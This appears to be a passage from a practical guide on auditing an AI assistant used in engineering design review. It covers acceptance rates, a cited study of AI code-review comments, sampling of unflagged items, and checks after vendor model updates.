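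Such a filter would be risky in design review. It learns what engineers tend to dismiss, so if they often dismiss real linework defects, it will start hiding flags for those defects. A team that wants a filter should train it on flags that a second engineer has judged to be real or false.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers. They counted a comment as resolved when somebody marked its discussion as closed. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates don't show that CodeRabbit, with its 36.4% acceptance rate, is worse, because the studies measured different things.

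Comments with a ready-made code change led to action most often, 75.5% of the time compared with 64.6% for those without one. This may be because such comments are better, or because applying the change takes less effort. A design assistant with an "apply correction" button could get more of its flags accepted, including the false ones. A statistical model based on the comments' characteristics predicted developers' responses only slightly better than chance. Given one useful comment and one that developers didn't act on, it ranked the useful one higher 58% of the time.

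Some outcomes in the logs were also wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment. They call resolution an imperfect proxy for usefulness, since developers can also mark a discussion as resolved without finding the comment useful.

To find out how often the assistant is right, a second engineer should regularly judge a random sample of both accepted and dismissed flags, without seeing the original decisions. This reveals false flags that engineers accepted and real defects that they dismissed.

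### Auditing what nobody flagged

Errors the assistant misses don't appear in its flags or in the engineers' responses to them. If the assistant stopped checking linework altogether, its log would look better, with fewer false flags and a higher acceptance rate.

The team can fill this gap by auditing a random sample of unflagged items after the review but before release. The auditors should not see the engineer's notes. In the worked package, one engineer finds about 60% of the defects in a single pass, so two working independently would find about 84%. If they check 300 items and find no defects, the defect rate among unflagged items is probably below 1%. That limit rises slightly after allowing for defects both auditors missed.

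An audit of this size takes about 10 hours and costs $1,000. If the original engineer found only a fifth of the misses, the audit would uncover between one and two more defects on average, so it should pay for itself. Its estimate for any one package is still imprecise, so the team should combine several audits from the same review stage. The team can also sample linework more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate.

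The team should also check whether the assistant had flagged each defect that surfaces later, through a builder's question or a failed prototype. If so, somebody wrongly dismissed the flag or failed to correct the defect. If not, the defect belongs in the test set.

### Signs of trouble

Near-total acceptance is a warning sign only if many of the flags are false. If engineers accept 95% of the worked package's 80 flags, they accept 76, and at least 44 of those are false. The same acceptance rate would be reasonable for the "likely" flags, 90% of which are real. The team should compare the acceptance rate with the positive predictive value (PPV) for each group of flags. If the acceptance rate is much higher, a second engineer should recheck the accepted flags before release and reverse any wrong changes. The engineers probably also need another practice session with convincing false flags,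 and the team should check that dismissing a flag takes no more effort than accepting it.

Review time can fall for a harmless reason, such as clearer evidence that makes flags quicker to check. But in the worked package, a drop from about 22 hours to seven would mean that hardly anyone is searching the unflagged items. The team would notice this much earlier if it recorded time spent searching unflagged items separately from time spent checking flags. If search time is falling, the team should restore the hours set aside for it and audit more unflagged items in the next few packages.

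A model update can make the confidence figures wrong. *RTLReviewBench* warns that its own results may change as providers update their models, and a vendor may not announce every update. The contract should require notice of updates, and the team should run the saved test set on each new version before engineers use it. The team should also keep checking how many live flags turn out to be real. If 90% of "likely" flags are still real, the next 20 will include 16 or fewer real ones about 13% of the time by chance, but 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. If 14 or fewer are real, the team should remove the likelihood figures until it has recalibrated them, or return to the old version if the vendor allows it.
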